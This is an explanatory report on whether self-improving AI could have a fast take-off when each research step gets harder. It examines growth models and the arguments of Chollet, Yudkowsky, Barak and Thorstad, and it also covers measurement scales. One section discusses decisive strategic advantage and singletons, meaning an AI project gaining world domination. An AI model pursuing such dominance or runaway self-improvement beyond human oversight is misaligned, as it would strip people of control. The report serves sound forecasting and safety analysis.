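# When each technological step is harder than the last: linear and exponential progress, AI take-off and the single dominant AI

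## Linear, exponential and faster growth, and what is meant by take-off

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. One objection is that in science and engineering, people usually make the easy discoveries first. Each further advance then takes more labour, money and equipment than the last, so a field can put in exponentially growing effort and make only steady progress. Some writers, including the AI researcher François Chollet, conclude that a self-improving AI would face the same difficulty and would never pull far ahead of everyone else. Others reply that AI research would be different because the researchers themselves would keep getting better. The dispute is therefore about how fast research gets harder and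 how fast researchers, human or artificial, improve.

### What goes in and what comes out

Research effort (hours of work, money, laboratory equipment and computing) is the input to technological progress. The output is a level of technology, a measure of how advanced something is, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. The two can grow in different ways, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from mistaking growth in one for growth in the other.

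Progress can be linear or exponential even when every step is harder than the last. An invented lamp industry shows how. Its research staff doubles every decade, so its input grows exponentially. If its lamps gain ten lumens per watt each decade, output grows linearly, and each gain takes twice the labour of the one before. If lumens per watt instead double each decade, output also grows exponentially, but each doubling still takes twice the labour of the one before.

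The distinction between inputs and outputs also applies to AI. Company spending on data centres is an input, however fast it grows, and what the resulting models can do has to be measured separately. Papers and patents are harder to classify because they are products of research, but counting them mostly measures how much research was done. The distinction is also harder to draw for AI than for lamps, because a better AI system is an output of research and becomes an input too once it can do research.

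### The growth equation

Much of the recent modelling of self-improving AI starts from one short equation, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the pace of progress, the amount by which the level of technology A rises per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall speed. The growth exponent p fixes how the pace depends on the level already reached. (Ord's letter for it is r, which other writers on the subject need for a different quantity.)

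When p = 0, the pace of progress does not depend on the level reached, so the technology gains the same amount every year and growth is linear. When p = 1/2, the level has to quadruple for the pace to double. When p = 1, doubling the level doubles the pace, so the percentage gain per year is constant and growth is exponential. When p = 2, doubling the level quadruples the pace. When p is negative, each advance slows the next, and growth is slower than linear.

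The table follows four technologies that all start at A = 1 and all start out gaining 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1/2 (quadratic) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
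| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | none |
| 50 | 6.00 | 12.25 | 148 | none |

After two years the four paths are within about 4% of one another. Ord stresses that measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy, so people can rarely tell from a short record which path they are on. After fifty years the exponential path is about 25 times as high as the linear one.

The last column breaks off because the hyperbolic curve has a vertical asymptote at year 10. The linear technology takes 10 years to double, then 20, then 40, while the exponential one takes 6.9 years every time. The hyperbolic one takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and these times add up to 10 years even though there are infinitely many doublings. Such growth is singular, meaning that in the model A passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord takes a concrete version from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985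 that AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the whole infinite series takes four.

Any p above 1 produces an asymptote in this equation, though it need not be near. At p = 1.1, with the same start as in the table, it arrives after 100 years, and by year 20 the technology has reached 9.3 against the exponential's 7.4. (Outside this family of equations, growth can outrun every exponential and still have no asymptote.)

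The bare equation has no term for inputs. Whatever researchers and money contribute sits inside k or, if progress itself brings in more of them, inside p. The economist Charles Jones separated the two in 1995, in an equation that Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β > 0 allows for ideas getting harder to find. If L is fixed, this is the power law again with p = 1 − β, which is below 1, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential progress. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real technology to growth in L, because technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially and the larger population kept producing ideas. A field can therefore have an exponent of one-half at constant staffing and still show clean exponential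 growth in the historical record because its staff grew, so anyone who quotes an exponent has to say what they held fixed.

Using such models doesn't require believing in infinite technology. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it, and he suggests reading the asymptote as a date before which something outside the model must take over. Ordinary exponential growth has the same limitation. Adding a small drag to the exponential equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, turns the curve into an S that flattens out at the level K. If K is 1,000, the drag slows growth by 1% when A is 10 and by half when A is 500, so growth looks exponential for a long time. A hyperbolic model may hold for a shorter time and still cover a wide range of ability, because it climbs so far in its last stretch (from 10 to 100 in under a year, in the table). The existence of a ceiling is therefore a weak objection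 to a model of explosive growth, and the ceiling's distance above the starting point matters much more.

### From Good's argument to take-off

The idea of a runaway AI is older than any of these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

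Good's argument depends on repetition, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good's words, and it doesn't specify how much each round adds. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability after fifty rounds is about 117 times its starting level. If instead the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, every machine still designs a better one, as Good described, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Progress levels off in this way if difficulty rises steeply enough.

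Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the term. According to *Superintelligence 6*, one of Katja Grace's chapter summaries for an online reading group, Bostrom called a take-off fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Usage has since changed. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, counts gradual improvement over months or years as slow, and cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pictures a slow take-off as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A three-year take-off would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by CeSIA's. A simpler division counts days to months as fast and years or decades as slow.

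For Bostrom, the duration of a take-off depends on the rate of improvement, which equals "optimisation power" (the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to make the system smarter). The dispute about rising difficulty is over how these two quantities change. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise sharply once AI passed what he called the crossover, the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. He thought a fast or moderate take-off likely but did not rule out a slow one. Grace was unconvinced. Her reconstruction of his argument in *Superintelligence 6* includes the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. People who think that every step is harder than the last reject that premise.

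The speed of a take-off depends on k as well as on p, which gives the shape of the growth curve. CeSIA pairs linear and exponential growth with slow take-off and hyperbolic growth with fast take-off, which is fine as a rule of thumb. But an AI whose ability doubled every week would be growing only exponentially, and it would be about a thousand times as able after ten weeks. Ord makes a similar point: if AI only repeated the human course of AI research at ten times the speed, the world would get a decade of progress every year, with the shape of the curve unchanged.

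### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Much of the worry about a fast take-off is about power. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, as Katja Grace reports in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The lead required can change over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

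A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

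Each of the three can occur without the others, though people often conflate them. If five rival companies all went from human-level AI to something far beyond it in the same month, that would be a fast take-off, but none of them would necessarily have a decisive lead. Grace points out that the copies of a single AI system could together out-produce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies.

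The United States in 1945, then the only country with atomic bombs, is the nearest historical candidate for a decisive strategic advantage without a singleton. Readers discussing Grace's summary disagreed about whether it qualified. One thought a first strike on Soviet cities could have won the world, while another thought a country that had survived the German invasion would also have survived a few bombs. The United States did not try, and no singleton formed. Even a country that has a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. A singleton could also form without a take-off or a conquest, for example if countries founded a world republic by treaty, with no AI involved.

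Bostrom connects the three by arguing that a faster take-off widens the gap between a project and its rivals, and that a big enough gap gives the project a decisive advantage. It is less clear that a slow take-off would prevent such an advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a slow take-off could also give one project this kind of lead, but he later added a note that his argument contained a big mistake. The withdrawal removes one argument for the possibility, but does not show that a slow take-off would stop one project from dominating.

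The case against a runaway AI, then, is a chain of four claims, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. Research steps get harder as a technology advances.
2. Progress is therefore linear, even when the effort behind it grows exponentially.
3. An AI that improves itself would therefore have a slow take-off.
4. No singleton would therefore form, because rivals would have time to keep up.

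## The argument that progress is linear because each step is harder

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012), who later became known for creating Keras, a widely used deep learning library, argued for the first three of these claims. The post is informal, and he told readers to treat its model as something they had read on a random blog. It still deserves a close reading because he put the argument into two small models that anyone can check.

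### Chollet's premises

Chollet begins with the growth in resources for science. By the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century (a doubling every 15 years). Computing power grew exponentially too. Each discovery also gives later researchers better tools and a better understanding of their field, which should speed up their work.

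Yet Chollet saw only linear progress in the output. He wrote that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that progress in those fifty years might even have been slightly less significant than in the fifty years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, he argued, while algorithm libraries were only a few times better. Writing in August 2012, before the deep-learning boom, he also said that AI and neuroscience had advanced slowly and linearly since the 1950s. These were impressions without measurements, though he later added a note to the post citing a survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. He rejected patent counts, a common argument for exponential progress, because he considered them a measure of input.

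He explains the gap by arguing that the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy. After each major discovery, the effort needed to reach the next one is multiplied by some factor. Physicists had made the big discoveries in quantum mechanics by 1930, and he thought no information theorist would ever surpass the 1948 paper that founded the field. Exponentially growing resources and better tools only offset this rising difficulty, so progress is linear.

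Chollet returned to the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet treats civilisation as a problem-solving system that already improves itself, since people use books, computers and institutions to build better ones. He says this loop has produced only "measurably linear progress", and that a superhuman AI would join it as one more tool. He thought that improving one part of such a system always makes another part the bottleneck. In computing, for example, he said that the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially while computers had become only incrementally more useful. One commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum thread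 about the essay, objected that this was a subjective claim with nothing to back it.

In a later interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet described where the extra difficulty comes from. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more of their time keeping up with one another. Newcomers to an old field such as quantum mechanics must learn a huge amount before they can contribute. Important experiments need ever more expensive equipment, because earlier researchers have already run the cheap ones. Chollet called this "exponential friction" and thought it would slow a self-improving AI in the same way, though he said this was his intuition and he had no mathematical proof.

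### A simulation of a scientific field

In the 2012 post, Chollet tried to show that difficulty rises exponentially by simulating a new field with 100 possible discoveries. He gave each discovery a random impact between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a random amount of effort required, also between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 effort points to use over a career. Each researcher picks, from the discoveries that remain, the set with the greatest total impact that 100 points can cover. (Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity.) Chollet used uniform distributions because he had no data and thought anything else would be too wild a guess.

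Over 100 runs, the first researcher's impact averaged 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and added that a field with a million discoveries would change only the scale of the graph.

His own numbers do not fit an exponential decline, in which each value is the same fraction of the one before. The second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, so the third should have achieved 39% as much as the second, or 120 points. The third averaged 246 points, which is 79% of the second's average.

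A short calculation gives the actual shape. (The calculation is original here and comes neither from Chollet nor from his critics.) Suppose that researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort. At any moment they have then used up everything above some ratio t of impact to effort. As long as t is at least 1, the discoveries above that ratio cost about 10,000/(6t²) effort points in total and have a total impact of about 10,000/(3t). The first n researchers have 100n effort points between them. Setting 100n equal to the total cost and solving for t gives

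cumulative impact ≈ 816√n

This is a power law, in which quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the total impact. It comes within 10% of all three of Chollet's averages, while an exponential decline is far off by the third researcher.

| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Power law, 816√n | Exponential decline fitted to the first two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| 2nd | 310 | 338 | 310 |
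| 3rd | 246 | 260 | 120 |
| 5th | not stated | 193 | 18 |
| 10th | not stated | 132 | 0.2 |

The power law holds until about the seventeenth researcher. By then two-thirds of the field's total impact has been achieved, and every remaining discovery requires more effort than it yields in impact. After that, each successive researcher's contribution falls linearly, reaching zero at about the fiftieth, when nothing is left to discover.

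When effort grows exponentially, the outcome depends on whether returns decline as a power law or exponentially. In the field with a million discoveries, if the number of researchers who have ever worked in it doubles every five years, starting from one, total impact under the power law doubles every ten years. This exponential progress lasts for about 87 years, until the 167,000th researcher. The last third of the impact then takes only about eight more years, and the field is finished. So Chollet's simulation, combined with his own premise about resources, produces a long run of exponential progress that ends abruptly, even though every researcher finds the work harder than the one before.

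None of this shows that real science follows a square-root law. The square root comes from the uniform distributions, under which a few discoveries have high impact and take almost no effort. Other distributions would give other curves. The result also depends on what counts as a unit of impact, which Chollet never defines.

### What linear progress requires

Linear progress does follow from a different assumption, that each equal step of progress costs a fixed multiple of the previous one. Let step n cost c·f^n, where c is a constant and f is greater than 1. The total cost of the first n steps is then roughly proportional to f^n, because the latest steps dominate the sum. If effort grows exponentially at rate g, the total effort spent by time t is roughly proportional to e^(gt). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

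n ≈ (g / ln f)·t + constant

Steps therefore arrive at the constant rate g/ln f. With constant effort, by contrast, each step takes f times as long as the last.

Suppose f is 2 and effort doubles every five years. Then g is (ln 2)/5, and g/ln f is one-fifth of a step a year, or one step every five years. The table compares this with a field whose effort never grows, assuming both complete their first step after five years.

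| Steps completed | Effort doubles every five years | Constant effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | year 5 | year 5 |
| 2 | year 10 | year 15 |
| 3 | year 15 | year 35 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 75 |
| 10 | year 50 | year 5,115 |

Under this rule for how difficulty grows, any steady exponential growth in effort produces linear progress, and g only sets the slope. Chollet's wording suggests a stricter condition, that resources must grow at the same rate as difficulty. If effort doubled every two and a half years, steps would come twice as often but still at even intervals. If effort stopped growing, progress would soon become very slow. Chollet drew a similar conclusion about science as a whole, which he expected to slow down as the resources devoted to it dwindle.

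Whether progress is linear therefore depends on how each successive researcher's contribution shrinks. The table gives three possibilities, again assuming that the number of researchers to date doubles every five years.

| Contribution of the nth researcher | Total after n researchers | Resulting progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shrinks like 1/√n | grows like √n | exponential, doubling every ten years |
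| shrinks like 1/n | grows like log n | linear |
| shrinks by a constant factor each time | approaches a ceiling | stops |

Chollet's simulation produced the first pattern while its supply of discoveries was plentiful, but his conclusion about science depends on the second. He described his result as an exponential decline from each researcher to the next, which is the third pattern, where even an exponentially growing workforce would only reach the ceiling sooner. The work keeps getting harder in all three patterns, so anyone arguing that rising difficulty makes progress linear has to show how fast the difficulty rises.

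In the podcast interview, Chollet suggested that the cancellation might also occur because science works like a market for discoveries, in which resources adjust to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects linear progress. If people invest less and progress slows, easier discoveries go unclaimed and someone steps in to take them. This would explain linear progress even if difficulty did not rise exponentially. But linear progress would then depend on how people allocate money and careers, and a company whose AI systems did most of its research might allocate resources quite differently.

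### The self-improving AI

Chollet's second model describes an AI that researches AI and rewrites its own code to include its discoveries. The first discovery takes a time ΔT and has an impact K. Knowledge speeds up later work by a factor that depends on the total impact so far and on a constant f_t. For equal effort, however, each discovery has a smaller impact than the last by a factor f_i, which is greater than 1. Chollet took this exponential decline from his simulation.

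The AI's total impact is then a sum of ever smaller terms, K/f_i + K/f_i² + K/f_i³ and so on, which approaches a finite number C. Once the total is close to C, a discovery takes about ΔT/(C·f_t). The Nth discovery has impact K/f_i^N, so the rate of progress is

C·K·f_t / (ΔT·f_i^N)

Only f_i^N changes in this expression, and because it keeps growing, the rate falls exponentially towards zero. Chollet compared the AI to a frustrated graduate student.

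Assuming a finite total guarantees that progress levels off, just as Good's chain of machines levels off if each gain is half the one before. An AI that worked a thousand times faster would reach the same ceiling sooner. The formula doesn't specify how far above human ability that ceiling lies. Chollet granted that progress could be "locally exponential" at first if enough big discoveries were available. He also allowed that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could make linear progress, or faster progress if those resources grew quickly enough.

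The outcome changes if the square-root law from Chollet's own simulation applies to the AI's research (this calculation is also original to this report). If the AI's research speed is proportional to its accumulated knowledge, then with ten times the knowledge it works ten times as fast, but under the square-root law each further unit of knowledge takes ten times as much effort. The AI therefore gains the same amount of knowledge every year, with no growth in outside resources, until the supply of discoveries runs low. This is linear progress (p = 0 in the growth equation). If difficulty rose slightly more slowly, progress would accelerate.

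Chollet anticipated the objection that real fields do not have a fixed stock of discoveries. The invention of the transistor, for example, opened up the question of what to do with transistors. He replied that his model also applies to such paradigm shifts. In his model, the pool of possible shifts is finite, researchers put exponentially growing resources into finding them, and the impact of each new one falls exponentially. The stock of available discoveries then expands only linearly, so science as a whole still advances linearly.

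This defence assumes, again without data, a finite pool and an exponential decline, now for paradigms instead of discoveries. It also fits poorly with the advice Chollet drew from it, that researchers should work on new paradigms because doing so is "so much more impact-efficient". A self-improving AI could presumably follow the same advice, yet his model of the AI includes only a single pool of discoveries and no new paradigms.

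Interconnects' more recent essay *Lossy self-improvement* makes a milder version of the prediction, without a finite total. It argues that an AI explosion requires a closed loop in which each generation of models improves the next by a larger amount than before, with no build-up of friction. The essay predicts that friction will prevent this and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Even with linear progress, it expects AI to cause socially destabilising changes within a few years.

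### Yudkowsky's and Barak's replies

Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Boaz Barak both answered Chollet's 2017 essay that December. Yudkowsky argued that Chollet's reasons for ruling out an intelligence explosion do not work, but he did not try to prove that one will happen.

Yudkowsky objected most directly to the claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. He answered that a graph of world economic output refutes this on almost any timescale. He added that bottlenecks have not stopped this growth, which implies that every necessary input has either kept up or been bypassed. This is a convincing reply to the general claim but a weaker one to the premise that each step is harder, because the economy's inputs grew too. Jones used that growth in inputs to reconcile exponential growth with ideas getting harder to find.

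Chollet wrote that physicists had made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine had advanced linearly on nearly all its measures for decades. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. He also thought that physicists might be running out of physics to discover, but that existing technology was still far from what physics allows.

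Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kinds of friction an AI would inherit. Yudkowsky pointed out that every human has to start learning from scratch, whereas software can copy what it knows. He also thought people combine their efforts badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. If large groups are that inefficient, the growth in the number of scientists overstates the growth in useful research effort, and some of what looks like rising difficulty is wasted or duplicated work. These points answer Chollet's worries about communication and training fairly well, but they do little to answer his third, the rising cost of experiments.

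Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed all that human players had learned. He asked why AI research should be different. One possible answer is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner in every game, so a program can generate millions of useful trials, whereas AI researchers have to run large experiments with often ambiguous results. Yudkowsky foresaw a reply like this and wanted sceptics to explain exactly which problems are unlike Go, and why. His challenge is fair, but success at Go does not by itself show how quickly AI research gets harder.

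Yudkowsky did accept diminishing returns. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and Yudkowsky responded by asking readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but to no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, and that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Someone can therefore believe in strong bottlenecks and still expect AI research to go far faster than it does now.

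Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, was more sympathetic to the essay. He agreed that people who changed the course of history typically did not do so through intelligence alone, and he disliked talk of AI systems as if they were a new species. But he disagreed with Chollet that scientific progress is linear. He wrote that it has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak expected the acceleration to continue, mainly through better tools.

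Chollet had already accepted the mechanism described in that reply in 2012. The two sides disagree about whether better tools more than offset rising difficulty or only keep pace with it, and neither gave measurements that could settle the question.

### Thorstad's argument from unsupported growth

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that does not depend on progress being linear. He questions the claim that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. But he argues that the claim about growth is "undersupported", so people should have little confidence in it until its defenders produce much better evidence.

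Rising difficulty is one of five reasons he gives, and he compares it to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. He cites drug development, where American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the falling productivity of computer-chip research.

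Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Whoever does the research will find the easy discoveries first. He does see "a sliver of truth" in the idea that AI could escape this, because part of the difficulty lies in mastering a growing body of knowledge, and AI is good at that. His argument answers Yudkowsky better than Chollet's friction does, because a well-organised researcher who never forgets anything may avoid some friction but will still run out of easy discoveries.

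The argument still doesn't settle how fast an AI would improve. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, and that it is compatible with AI researchers having great advantages. He also notes that even many arguments for the singularity hypothesis include diminishing returns in their models, but replies that a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. If productivity fell by 5% a round, it would be down to about 8% of its starting value after fifty rounds. But gains in research ability also compound. If each round also made the AI a 10% more effective researcher, progress after fifty rounds would be about nine times as fast as at the start.

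Thorstad gives other reasons that do not depend on the pond analogy: an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and growth eventually runs into limits of energy, money and physics. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent than those of 1972.

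Thorstad then examines two philosophers who defend the hypothesis. David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence lead to at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human came with an enormous difference in what they designed. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement.

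Bostrom's argument depends on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, changes as the system improves. If a system's research effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supported this assumption by supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with the history of computer hardware and software. Thorstad points out that the research effort behind chips had risen steeply, and that each improvement had become harder to achieve. He is right about that history, which removes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance but does not show how recalcitrance will change once AI systems do the research.

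Thorstad's emphasis on sustained growth also guards against careless extrapolation. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore need to show that rapid growth would continue over many orders of magnitude, which a few years of rapid improvement can't establish.

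He overstates his case when he writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". A lack of good evidence for sustained acceleration justifies low confidence in the hypothesis, but showing that it is false requires evidence about actual growth rates. His target is also narrow. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he treats such exponential growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Someone who expected that pace could accept nearly everything in his paper and still expect AI a thousand times as capable within two decades.

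## Why the same progress can look linear or exponential on different scales

Chollet thought scientific progress was linear and Barak thought it was accelerating, but neither said what units he was using, and the answer can depend on the units. If a quantity multiplies by ten every decade, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. A change of scale can even turn acceleration into a slowdown. In Ord's example, a score that rises as t^10 gains more each year than the year before, while its logarithm, which rises as 10 log t, gains less each year.

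Some scales cannot show whether progress is linear or exponential. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that linear growth means something only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Exponential growth also needs a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks. Its zero is only the point where water freezes, so water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C.

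### Chess ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computer hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

These are Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

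Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale. Ord explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more fundamental measure, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Felten put the historical growth at about 50 Elo points a year, which means strength grew by about a third every year.

| Years of progress | Elo points gained | Strength multiplied by | Expected score against the original program |
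| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,600 | 99.98% |

The rating grows linearly, the strength grows exponentially, and the score against the old program flattens out just below 100%.

Felten considered what would happen if designing AI systems were like playing chess, so that exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence gave only linear improvements in its design skill. He modelled this by having intelligence grow at a rate proportional to its logarithm. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He said nobody could know whether design resembles chess in this way, but he found it very plausible. He thought people who expect an intelligence explosion have to explain why design would be different.

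His model implicitly chooses a scale by assuming that each point of design skill adds a fixed amount to intelligence every year. Each point could instead add a fixed percentage, which is how hardware and algorithms improved in his chess example. Design skill would still be the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence A would grow at a rate proportional to A log A. Ord shows that this equation gives doubly exponential growth, which overtakes every ordinary exponential. We can't determine from chess ratings which version is right, because they measure who beats whom and not how much a better designer adds to the next design.

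### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a similar pattern in five fields. In each, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing power increased tenfold.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation in performance that computing power explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
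| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Prediction of protein structures | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

The data are uneven. The protein result comes from only five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported their computing power. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped three, two because they had too few data points and one because its records were implausible. For BP, the remaining company, they first removed a trend in which the success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out.

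Thompson and colleagues contrast these results with the power laws that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. In chess, the contrast comes from the choice of scale. Ten times the computing adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies strength by four, so strength follows a power law in computing with an exponent of about 0.6. Returns still diminish, because strength grows by a smaller factor than computing does, but on this scale exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in strength.

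Weather forecasting is a better example of linear progress. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation. Each tenfold increase in computing power improves accuracy by a third of a degree, so one more degree of accuracy takes a thousand times the computing power. A degree is a physical unit that farmers and energy companies already use, and there is no good reason to replace it with its exponential.

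Thorstad cites the five-field study to support his claim that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. In the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, the researcher Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. Sevilla's point limits what the study can show about self-improvement, because Thompson and colleagues measured how computing power improves results in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, where better results don't produce more computing power.

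### Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

Two common measures of general AI progress also give different curves. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Because the scale has no true zero, a model that scores 165 is 15 points ahead of one that scores 150, but not 10% better.

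The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it at a stated success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which each system succeeded half the time. This 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

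In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best ECI score has recently grown by about 15 points a year. Epoch also says that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would therefore double three times a year, or once every four months. The table applies this rule from GPT-5 onwards, starting from the 214 minutes (3.6 hours) that METR (2026) gave for that model in January.

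| Months after GPT-5 | ECI at 15 points a year | 50% time horizon by Epoch's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| 4 | 155 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 160 | 14 hours |
| 12 | 165 | 29 hours |

The last four months add as many ECI points as the first four, but they add four times as many hours to the time horizon. Progress would therefore look linear on a chart of ECI and exponential on a chart of time horizons, even if both covered the same models.

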